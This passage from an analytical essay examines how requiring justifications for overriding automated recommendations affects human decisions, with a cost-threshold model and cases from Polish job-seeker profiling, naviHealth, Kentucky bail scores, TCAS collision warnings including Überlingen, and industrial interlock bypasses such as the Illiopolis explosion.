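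Many justification fields have no known reader. A doctor who expects nobody to read the answer is not accountable in the psychologists' sense, and filling in the field is just a small chore. This may help explain the random letters in Riyadh.

If someone will read the justification, the doctor can often guess what that reader thinks, because the alert has just stated the recommended course. Accountable justification may therefore work mainly through conformity. This helps when the guideline is nearly always right, as with the advice against antibiotics for colds, but is dangerous when the advice is often wrong. Conformity may also be temporary. Tetlock describes "elastic-band" shifts, in which people return to their old position once the audience has gone, and antibiotic prescribing rose again after the justification prompts stopped.

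Most fields ask users why they are overriding, which invites a conclusion such as "clinically appropriate". Asking what they checked would be better because it would come closer to process accountability. Tone may matter as well. Patil and colleagues contrast an instruction to "justify" one's views with a request to "help us to understand why you see things as you do", though they note that researchers have not fully investigated the effects of such wording. Even a polite question may achieve little with doctors who have dismissed dozens of irrelevant alerts that day and see no good reason for the software to question them.

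A design that met more of the conditions would ask for the doctor's thinking earlier and send it to someone whose opinion the doctor could not predict. For example, when a patient on warfarin had an infection, the software could ask how the doctor planned to treat it before recommending anything. A colleague could then discuss a few of the answers with the doctor each month. The antibiotic, testing and opioid trials did not try this. It would take far more time than choosing from a menu, so a hospital could probably do it only for a few dangerous decisions.

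## When only disagreement has to be explained

Most justification requirements apply only to overrides, so a doctor has to make more effort to disagree with the machine than to agree with it. The extra effort can lead a doctor who is unsure to agree, though it has little effect on one who is certain.

### The cost of disagreeing

Suppose a person thinks there is a probability *q* that the machine is wrong. Let *L* be the loss from following a wrong machine, *M* the loss from wrongly overruling it, and *c* the cost of justifying an override, all measured as the person feels them. Following the machine has an expected loss of *qL*. Overriding it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*M*, plus *c*. The person therefore overrides when

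*qL* > (1 − *q*)*M* + *c*,

which is the same as

*q* > (*M* + *c*) / (*L* + *M*).

If *L* and *M* are both 10, the threshold depends on *c* as follows.

| Cost of justifying (*c*) | How likely a machine error must seem before the person overrides |
|---|---:|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2, such as pasting a stock phrase | 51% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 10 | 100% |

When *c* is 4, someone who thinks the machine is 60% likely to be wrong follows it anyway, and their acceptance looks the same in the log as one from a colleague with no doubts. When *c* is 10, nobody overrides the machine, however sure they are that it is wrong.

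Whether this filtering helps depends on how accurate people's doubts are. If the person who thinks the machine is 60% likely to be wrong has judged the odds correctly, following it has an expected loss of 6 and overruling it a loss of 4, leaving *c* aside, so keeping quiet adds 2 to the expected loss. But if the person is overconfident and the machine is wrong in only 40% of such cases, the two figures swap and the requirement prevents an expected loss of 2. The bail judges whose overrides mostly did no better than chance needed more filtering, and the Allegheny call screeners who noticed faulty scores needed less. Either way, the requirement filters by confidence, so a person who is certain but mistaken will still override the machine.

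What *c* consists of also matters. If it is the doctor's time, the hospital loses that time too, and might reasonably decline to use 4 units of it to avoid an expected loss of 2. If *c* is the fear of awkward questions, the hospital saves nothing when the doctor keeps quiet, and the patient bears the risk. In both cases, the people who maintain the alerts never learn of the doctor's doubt.

Boilerplate returns the threshold almost to what it would be without the requirement. An organisation can reject stock phrases or audit the entries, but this raises *c* again and hides more of the milder doubts.

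*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses a related problem, in which people face an extra penalty only if their override proves wrong. Its example is a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice and gets into trouble if the defendant commits a crime. If that penalty is *d*, the threshold for overriding becomes (*M* + *d*) / (*L* + *M* + *d*). A penalty of 4 raises it only from 50% to about 58%, because someone who is probably right will probably not be penalised. A sufficiently burdensome form can deter even a person who is certain, but no penalty of this kind can, however large.

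The penalty still makes people follow recommendations too often, and when they do, their private information doesn't affect the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should make no recommendation when its prediction is least certain. The person would lose some information from the machine but, with no default to depart from, could freely use their own knowledge in these borderline cases.

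### Job seekers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the program in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. It filled in the answers to eight of its 24 questions, such as age and education, from existing records. A counsellor interviewed the person and ticked answers to the rest. The program then scored the answers and proposed a profile. People in profile III, supposedly the furthest from finding work, could not use the offices' regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them hardly existed.

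A counsellor could accept the proposed profile without explanation but had to type a justification to change it. The ministry could see every change, and a warning highlighted in green reminded counsellors that the system recorded them all. Because the unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal, the counsellor's override was the main protection against a wrong classification.

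Counsellors seldom changed a profile. According to ministry figures, 49.3% of them had done so at least once, but they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. A later study by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, put the share below 4%. The researchers say counsellors were reluctant partly because justifying a change took time and could attract the ministry's attention.

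Counsellors had little time to write justifications. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in 2015 69% of the interviews lasted no more than four minutes. Spending two minutes on a justification would have extended a four-minute interview to six. The loss from a wrong profile fell mainly on the job seeker. If a counsellor feels only a tenth of the losses in the example above, so that *L* and *M* are each 1, a cost of 1 is enough to prevent every override.

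Many offices were dissatisfied with profiling despite the low rate. The Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the explanatory memorandum to the bill that abolished profiling, reports a 2016 survey of 327 employment offices in which 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Many of the complaints were about the fixed menu of help attached to each profile, which moving someone to a different profile would not always have solved. But the memorandum also reports that national auditors found job seekers struggling to understand some of the questions in most of the offices they inspected. This could have led to wrong profiles, so counsellors probably did have mistakes to correct.

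Counsellors' own accounts and the ministry's training materials partly explain why counsellors changed profiles. In the materials, the ministry told them they could do so if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers, which made suspicion of the client an approved reason. The program also offered 22 answers to a question about obstacles to finding work, but none of them was homelessness or a criminal record, so some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score.

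Others chose the nearest answer on the list. One ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought their only problem was the lack of an address. Counsellors did not have to justify answers like this, although they could change the score as effectively as an override. A counsellor who disagreed with the likely result could therefore influence it before the program calculated it, and the log would record that she had accepted the program's proposal.

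GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many counsellors treated the computer as the final decision maker, while others sometimes adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person. Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020) reports that the questionnaire began to circulate online, and that some job seekers chose answers that would get them profile III, so that the office would leave them alone. The rate of recorded changes is therefore a poor measure of how often counsellors, or anyone else, disagreed with the program.

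It is also impossible to say how much the justification requirement lowered that rate, because every office used the same software, which left no comparison group. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that researchers have concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation. Her study of the Polish program finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped how staff oversaw it. A counsellor with a four-minute interview might have accepted most profiles even if changing them took a single click.

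The government abolished profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis. Flaszyńska reports that the ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid and added the option of typing answers. Counsellors could still consult a score, but they no longer had to explain why they departed from it, because it no longer determined what help they could offer.

### Rehabilitation stays at naviHealth

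Employees who disagree with an automated prediction can face far worse than having to fill in a form. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, managed care for older patients who went to a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Its program, nH Predict, estimated how many days each patient would need. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, down from an earlier target of 3%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the program was only a guide and did not decide what the insurer would cover.

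For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee could perhaps meet the target as an average over many patients, but an extra week for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. The reports describe a performance target but no clear equivalent of the Polish text box, so employees had to account to their managers more for the size of their deviations than for their reasons.

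In the model, the risk of losing a job is part of *c*. If an employee counts dismissal as a loss of 50 and thinks deviating from the prediction carries a one-in-five chance of dismissal, *c* is 10. If *L* and *M* are also 10, that employee would follow the prediction even when certain it was wrong.

A target like this also makes the program look accurate. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient goes home, the stay matches the prediction, whether or not the patient had recovered. Disagreement is then more likely to come from patients and their families. A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in the same month alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure may overstate the error rate for all denials. It still suggests that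 some employees had good grounds to disagree with the program before patients appealed.

### Bail in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky had less to fear from disagreeing. A 2011 state law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail. The default for defendants with low or moderate scores was release without payment, and a judge who departed from it had to give the court a reason. A phrase such as "flight risk" could be enough, so *c* was small.

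Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the share of defendants released before trial. These changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits, which the model predicts if reasons become easier to give with practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

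How judges weigh the possible mistakes may explain more than the effort of writing a phrase does. If a judge follows the default and the defendant commits a serious crime, the public may blame the judge. If the judge demands money from someone who would have behaved well, few people will know. *L* may then be much larger than *M*. With *L* at 30, *M* at 10 and *c* at 1, a judge would override whenever the chance that the default was wrong seemed greater than 27.5%, so many overrides would come from judges who thought the default was probably right.

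A recommendation can also change these losses. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright (2023) found that recommendations affected Kentucky judges' decisions separately from the information in the score. Her explanation is that a recommendation to release partly protects a judge from blame if the case goes badly, which would reduce *L*. If *L* fell from 30 to 15 in the example, the threshold would rise from 27.5% to 44% without any change in the justification requirement. Any increase in releases from the law may therefore have come mostly from the default rather than the need to explain.

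In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Requiring a short reason for each override did not prevent this disparity, and someone reading reasons such as "flight risk" one at a time could not have noticed it.

### Who should have to explain

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to a wider group of rules that depend on a person to correct an algorithm. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also give algorithms undeserved legitimacy, because an agency can defend a faulty one by saying that a human makes the final decision.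 When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that human.

The Polish case fits this argument. Even the government's memorandum for abolishing profiling states that the counsellor made the final decision. Yet the ministry had adjusted the scoring formula so that roughly 20%, 60% and 20% of people would fall into the three profiles, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. A counsellor could correct a mistake about one person but not a formula built around quotas. UnitedHealth's description of its program as a guide raises a similar problem if employees who treated it as one could lose their jobs.

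European data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, so organisations have an incentive to show that a person took part. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes official European guidance that organisations cannot avoid these rules by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Requiring reasons only for disagreement may push people towards token oversight. But a low override rate does not prove that this has happened, because people should rarely overrule an accurate algorithm.

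The main reply to Green is that officials who can depart from an algorithm without explanation may be inconsistent and biased themselves. Green acknowledges the problem. Discretion lets an official respond to a person's circumstances, but it also makes the result depend on that official's judgement and morals and can lead to arbitrary treatment. An algorithm at least gives the same answer for the same inputs, although that answer may be consistently unfair. Albright's findings on race show that biased discretion is a real danger. If the Kentucky judges had not needed to state a reason, defendants would have had even less to challenge.

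The disagreement is partly about which overrides a justification requirement would prevent. It will prevent some careless ones, because a careless official may not bother to write a justification. It is much less likely to stop a biased official who feels certain, and it may stop a conscientious but hesitant official who has noticed a real error. The reply therefore supports checking how officials use their discretion, but it does not show that a text box on each override is an adequate check.

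Green proposes shifting the burden of explanation to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. This justification would be public, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had passed a democratic review. Under such a rule, the Polish ministry would have had to justify its quotas before asking counsellors to explain any exceptions.

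This would deal with faults that affect everyone, but an approved algorithm will still make mistakes about individuals. Someone will need the power to correct them, and the Allegheny screeners show that staff can sometimes do this well. Green would allow human oversight but require evidence for it. An agency that wanted to make overrides harder for its staff would then have to show that the overrides it prevented were mostly bad.

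### Explaining agreement as well

An organisation could remove the imbalance by also asking for reasons when people agree. If *a* is the burden of explaining an agreement, the threshold becomes (*M* + *c* − *a*) / (*L* + *M*). When *a* equals *c*, the two burdens cancel, and the threshold in the example returns to 50%. But staff would then have to explain every decision, which would have been unrealistic for counsellors with four minutes per interview.

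Sampling would reduce the work. Suppose staff make 1,000 decisions, including 20 overrides, and must explain every override and a random 5% of agreements. This would produce 20 reasons for disagreeing and 49 for agreeing. Those reasons could reveal people who follow the machine without checking, but the requirement would do little to encourage more overrides. With *c* at 4, the expected burden of agreeing would be only 0.2, and the threshold would fall from 70% to 69%.

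If the organisation instead sampled agreements and overrides at the same rate, even a low one, the threshold would return to 50%. But a 5% sample would include only about one of the 20 overrides. An organisation that mainly wants to remove the pressure to agree should sample both equally, while one that needs to investigate each override would have to keep asking about all of them. Equal sampling would also work less well in practice than in the model, because "I agree with the score" is easier to write than a defence of disagreeing.

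No published trial seems to have tested sampling agreements in this way. The closest experimental evidence comes from the simulated flights, where participants were accountable for accuracy whether they agreed or disagreed with the automation, but those experiments did not test written reasons.

Researchers can also learn about agreement by listening to people decide. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. An override log would probably miss this, because a middling score gives no clear advice to override. The finding also suggests that the workers were already treating such scores much like the "don't know" answer that McLaughlin and Spiess recommend. Recording discussions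 captures reasons without extra typing, but it only works where people decide by talking to one another. They may also speak more guardedly if they know managers will read the transcript.

An easier option would be to let people tick a box to record their doubts when they follow a recommendation. The doctor who cancelled the antibiotic could mark the alert as questionable without having to defend a different decision. This might capture many of the doubts between 50% and 70% that a justification requirement hides. But people would use the box only if they trusted the organisation, because a doctor who ticked it and then followed bad advice would have left a record of suspecting that the advice was wrong.

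## Aviation: act first and explain afterwards

A pilot with seconds to avoid a collision has no time to write down a reason. Aviation rules therefore let pilots depart from a regulation or a controller's instruction at once and explain later, in some cases only if asked. Flight recordings can show what the pilot did, including decisions the pilot never mentioned.

### Emergency authority

The US rule 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) gives the pilot in command final authority over operating the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must send a written report only if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

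A related rule, 91.123, covers clearances, which are controllers' permissions to fly a certain route or height. Under the rule, eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, pilots may depart from a clearance in an emergency or in response to a collision warning, but they must tell controllers as soon as possible. If controllers give a pilot priority in an emergency, they can also ask for a detailed report within 48 hours, even if the pilot broke no rule.

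The controller needs to know immediately that an aircraft has left its expected path, and a few words over the radio are enough. The written report explains why, which can wait until the aircraft has landed. But 91.3 requires a written report only if someone asks for one, so these reports are not a complete record of emergency decisions.

### Collision warnings and the Überlingen accident

Many aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report each aircraft's height. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, explains the system in its Network Manager's 2017 study, *TCAS RA not Followed*. TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which helps the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction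 about vertical speed, such as "Climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

Pilots must respond to the first resolution advisory within five seconds and to any later one within two and a half. At the standard climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, a pilot who spent ten seconds filling in a reason field before climbing would lose about 250 feet of separation. The system also has no convenient point at which to require a reason, because a pilot can override an advisory just by leaving the controls alone. A doctor's order, by contrast, waits in the software until the doctor signs it. Pilots also can't stop the aircraft to wait for approval, whereas a factory worker can often stop a machine while a supervisor decides whether to permit a bypass.

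International rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over an advisory. According to the Swiss aviation regulator's page *Resolution advisories* (2025), pilots must obey advisories immediately even when they contradict air traffic control. The controller may not know about the advisory, and the other aircraft's crew is probably already following its half of the coordinated manoeuvre.

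On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels (FAA, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*) collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS had told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend, but the controller, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

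FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators named two immediate causes: controllers did not notice the danger in time, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction. The investigators also criticised the procedures for responding to collision-avoidance advisories, which national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted differently. The Tupolev's crew therefore had to choose between a machine and a person without a consistent rule about which to obey. If someone had asked them to justify overriding the advisory, the controller's instruction would have sounded like an acceptable reason.

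US airlines had raised the problem of conflicting instructions years earlier. According to an FAA rulemaking notice (1995), their trade association petitioned for permission to deviate from a clearance when responding to TCAS, and the FAA published the petition in 1989. The permission is now in 14 CFR 91.123.

That rule requires pilots to notify controllers after following an advisory that conflicts with their clearance. A pilot who ignores the advisory and keeps to the clearance has nothing to report, so the radio messages cannot be used to count ignored advisories. The burden of reporting falls on pilots who follow the automation, whereas most hospital software places the burden on users who override it.

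TCAS can respond to some overrides by detecting whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, without needing the pilot's reason. Both aircraft at Überlingen had version 7, which could fail to reverse its instructions when two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height while both climbed or both descended. According to the Network Manager's study, version 7.1 detects when one crew is not following its advisory and can reverse the instruction to the other. It does so only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest.

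### How often pilots follow the advisory

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace to measure how pilots responded to 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. It judged each response by two methods. The strict one compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the required speed. The other allowed the pilot five seconds to react and accounted for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

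| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| In the right direction but too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The percentages exclude 144 advisories that told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages did not include the limits. The published totals for the second method also leave out 135 shorter instructions to level off. Adding those 135 back, using figures elsewhere in the study, does not change any of the rounded percentages.

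The two methods differ most on opposite responses. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to level off. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and slows the climb at the expected rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds. The strict method can count this as an opposite response because the aircraft is still going up. The second method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may overcount opposite responses, but they could not confirm this without data from the aircraft.

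Even by the more lenient method, pilots correctly followed only about 30% of instructions to climb and 34% of instructions to descend, the most demanding kinds, compared with more than 60% of instructions to level off. Slow reactions do not seem to explain all of these failures. After eight seconds, 35 crews had not responded to an instruction to climb. The advisory ended for 13 of them within the next four seconds. Of the other 22, 20 had still not responded by then and two were moving the wrong way.

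Poor responses appear to reduce separation, although the evidence is thin. Among the closest encounters involving an instruction to descend, the average vertical gap by the strict method was 407 feet when the pilot followed the instruction (four cases), 295 feet when the response was too weak (twelve cases), and 60 feet when the pilot did the opposite (two cases).

### The reasons pilots give

The radar study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. The Network Manager had already asked pilots about this in an anonymous online survey, which 3,800 answered. Of the 1,321 who had received an advisory in the previous five years and continued with the questions, 194 reported at least one advisory that they could not follow or did not follow precisely.

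The 131 pilots who answered this question chose their reasons from a list. The most common reason, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by sight. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could act, 11% that they were close to the ground, and about 4% that a controller had told them to do something else. According to the study, about 38% of the reasons might be legitimate, including closeness to the ground and very short advisories. Seeing the other aircraft is not included, because a pilot has little chance of confirming in time that it is the one causing the advisory or of judging its path.

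In one of the study's cases, the crew of a regional jet approaching an airport told the controller that they could see an ultralight. TCAS then instructed them to climb, but the pilot thought the ultralight was above them and decided to pass beneath it. It was actually 200 feet below. The jet descended through the ultralight's height, and the two passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. If the pilot had been required to enter a reason for overriding TCAS, "traffic in sight" would have been true, even though the pilot had misjudged where the traffic was.

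In another case, the crew of a Boeing 777 received a TCAS instruction to descend through the height of a small jet climbing below them. The captain thought descending would bring the aircraft closer together, so the crew levelled off instead. The study attributes this partly to a lack of training. The explanation is useful because it identifies something an airline can teach: TCAS may direct one aircraft through another's height if it calculates that this will leave more space between them.

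Pilots' accounts are much less useful for estimating how often pilots don't follow advisories. The Network Manager estimated the rate at about 11% from the survey. Earlier keyword searches of databases found 4% worldwide and 1% in Europe, while an analysis of European data from 2011 found 35%.

Comparing the survey with the later radar study suggests that much of the gap lies in weak responses. If the 139 survey answers about what crews did are typical, crews did not manoeuvre in about 5% of all advisories and manoeuvred too weakly in about 4%. The radar figures, using the method that allows for reaction time, are 9% and 31%. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and regions. But the large difference in weak responses makes sense if many pilots moved in the right direction and believed they had complied.

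These pilots would not fill in a reason field either, because they do not know they have overridden anything. The same applies to pilots who misunderstand an instruction. An older version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent, but many increased it instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which is easier to understand.

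Altitude is another reason to doubt that the survey explains most poor responses. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that pilots did not follow occurred below 3,000 feet, where pilots can often see other traffic. In the radar data, the strict method classed 72% of responses to climb instructions above about 29,000 feet as too weak, though pilots are less likely to see other aircraft at that height. Seeing the other aircraft may explain many of the overrides that pilots remember, but it is a less convincing explanation for weak responses at high altitude.

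### Continuing an unstable approach

Pilots also often continue a landing when company rules require them to abandon it. An approach is stable when the aircraft is within set limits, such as those on speed and rate of descent, by a certain height above the runway. If it is not, the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. This is a written rule rather than a command from a machine, but it raises the same question of how an organisation learns about disagreement when nobody has time to explain it.

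Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) estimates that 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those. At these rates, crews would go around in about 120 of the 4,000 unstable approaches in every 100,000 approaches, and continue the other 3,880.

The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, hired a consultancy, The Presage Group, to find out why. The Foundation's paper to an international safety group, *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017), describes the subject as the psychology of "intentional non-compliance". The word "intentional" matters because a crew that knowingly continues needs a different remedy from one that has not noticed its speed is too high.

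Experience may partly explain why crews continue unstable approaches. Most of these approaches end without an accident, so each safe landing can make the go-around rule seem unnecessarily strict, much as doctors who see repeated irrelevant alerts come to expect another false alarm. Going around also has risks, as Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* acknowledges. A crew may therefore see a familiar landing as safer than an unexpected climb.

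The crew could be right about that landing while the rule still prevents accidents overall. The Foundation considers failure to go around the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents. The 3% figure alone does not show how many of the continued approaches were dangerous. Some of the non-compliance may be harmless if the limits are too strict. To find out, an airline would need to compare outcomes for different kinds of deviation.

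### Recordings and confidential conversations

Flight data monitoring lets an airline find these events without relying on crew reports. Software searches the aircraft's recorded flight data for signs such as an advisory followed by too little change in vertical speed, or a landing that continued outside the limits. IATA, the airlines' international trade association, recommends checking every airline's TCAS responses this way, using the method that allows for reaction time, and correcting problems through training.

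The recording shows what the aircraft did, but not why the crew flew it that way. At many airlines, a "gatekeeper", often a pilot whom the pilots' union trusts, can link the recording to the crew's names and phone them in confidence to ask. The call can reveal more than a text box because the gatekeeper can ask what the crew saw, what they expected to happen, and whether the rule made sense. Managers receive the lesson without the crew's names.

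In the United States, pilots can also report events voluntarily and confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The FAA also generally agrees not to use data from approved monitoring programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. These exceptions make candour harder in the cases that matter here, because a pilot who chose to ignore a rule, unlike one who misread an instrument, may have to admit that the act was deliberate.

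The workload depends heavily on the kind of event. One large European short-haul airline, cited in the Network Manager's study, had about one resolution advisory per 3,300 flights. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would have about 30, few enough for a gatekeeper to discuss each one with the crew. At the Foundation's rates, the same airline would have nearly 3,900 continued unstable approaches, so it would have to review only the most serious or a sample. A hospital that produces millions of alerts would have to be even more selective.

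| | Reason box | Flight data with confidential follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Overrides that pass through the software | Any event that matches the recorded criteria, even if the crew was unaware of it |
| Candour | Depends on who will read the entry | Depends on trust in the gatekeeper and protection from punishment |
| Cost | A little time at every override | No time during the flight, but equipment, analysis and staff afterwards |

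Automatic detection is limited by what is recorded and the criteria applied. In the radar study, the rate of opposite responses fell from 34% to 1% when the method changed, even though the flights were the same. Recordings also cannot show whether the crew had the other aircraft in sight. Much of the data stays inside individual airlines. Michalski and Drozdowski used radar because logistic, commercial and legal obstacles made most data from the aircraft unavailable. IATA's *SIRM Insights* reports that low participation in its data exchange also limited an analysis of TCAS events from 2022 to 2024.

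Pilots may also withhold details when their answers are confidential. In the Network Manager's anonymous survey, 55 of the 194 pilots who admitted not following an advisory declined to say how many times it had happened. First officers reported more of these events than their share of the other answers would suggest, perhaps because they were more willing to describe a captain's decision than captains were to describe their own. Pilots who do explain themselves know how the flight ended and, like the participants in Tetlock's experiments, may defend a decision they have already made.

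Some overrides remain unexplained even after a full investigation. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article on the Network Manager's findings, describes a near miss over Switzerland in 2011. A business jet's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb, and came within 50 feet vertically and about a kilometre horizontally of an airliner. Both business jet pilots were experienced and held management positions at their company, whose procedures required them to follow TCAS. The investigators could not explain why they did not follow it.

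## Industrial interlocks: permitted and hidden bypasses

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a chemical plant can usually leave a valve shut while a manager considers a request to bypass its interlock, so managers can require much more than a reason. A well-run plant treats a bypass as a temporary equipment change that needs approval, a substitute safeguard and an end date. But workers can also defeat many interlocks with an air hose, a spare key or a login someone left open, and these bypasses may go unrecorded.

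### How a bypass permit works

Some bypasses are necessary. Suppose a sensor stops a pump when the level in a tank gets too high, and a technician has to test the sensor while the tank is in use. The technician asks for a permit, naming the interlock, the reason and the time needed. Someone who knows the process works out what could go wrong during the test and chooses a substitute safeguard, such as a worker who watches a second gauge and can stop the pump by hand. If a manager approves the request, operators enter the bypass in a log that every shift can see, and the permit expires at a set time. Afterwards the technician restores the interlock, and a second person checks that it works.

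The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, lets a plant run with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. The US version, ANSI/ISA 84.00.01, requires a key lock or password on bypass switches, according to *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board's earlier report, *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), summarises guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body. The guidance calls for a formal bypass policy, monitoring of the process during the bypass, a time limit, and documents that reach everyone affected.

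A typed reason provides much less than a permit does. A doctor who types "will monitor" decides alone, and the order goes ahead whether or not anyone monitors the patient. Under a permit, a second person judges the request, and the monitoring is a condition of approval. The permit's expiry date matters because an interlock that a technician forgets to restore stays off for every later shift, whereas a doctor's override normally applies to one order.

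Even a short bypass can cancel out the reliability of good equipment. Let *p* be the chance that a working interlock fails when the plant needs it, and *b* the share of the time that it is bypassed. If danger is as likely during a bypass as at other times, and there is no substitute safeguard, the chance of having no protection when it is needed is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*p*.

If *p* is 1%, bypassing the interlock 1% of the time roughly doubles this chance, to 2%. Bypassing it 10% of the time raises the chance to 10.9%. The real figure may be higher, because people often bypass interlocks during startups and faults, when the process is least stable.

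### The air hose at Illiopolis

On 23 April 2004, an explosion at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and severely injured three. The plant made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, in pressurised reactors. Workers emptied each reactor through a valve at the bottom. An interlock kept the valve shut when the reactor's pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch (psi), because opening it then could fill the building with vinyl chloride.

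The plant's former owner, Borden Chemical, had built in a way to bypass the interlock. If the pressure in a reactor rose too high, workers were supposed to open its bottom valve and connect it to an empty reactor, which the interlock would have prevented. Borden therefore fitted the valves with quick-connect air hoses, so that a worker could disconnect a valve from its controls and force it open with an emergency air supply. The procedure required a supervisor's spoken permission, but the supervisor did not have to watch.

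That night, a worker was washing out a reactor called D306. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that he probably went downstairs to drain it and mistakenly walked to D310, the reactor in the same position in another group of four. D310 was full and at about 70 psi, so its valve would not open. He probably thought the valve was faulty and used the emergency air hose to open it. The worker died, so investigators inferred this from the equipment. They found the pressure washer still inside D306, and D310 empty with the emergency air hose attached to its valve.

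If this worker had been required to enter a reason, "valve stuck" would have been an honest answer. A second person upstairs could have told him which reactors were running, because the instruments that showed this were there. But there was no intercom, and workers did not normally carry radios. Formosa had also abolished the job of group leader when it bought the plant in 2002. Group leaders had known when a bypass was acceptable and could usually get the supervisor's permission for one.

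Hiding the bypass also made the emergency worse. According to the shift supervisor, the worker told nobody what he had done. The operators upstairs probably assumed that equipment had failed, and they stayed to relieve the pressure instead of leaving. The vapour exploded within about five minutes.

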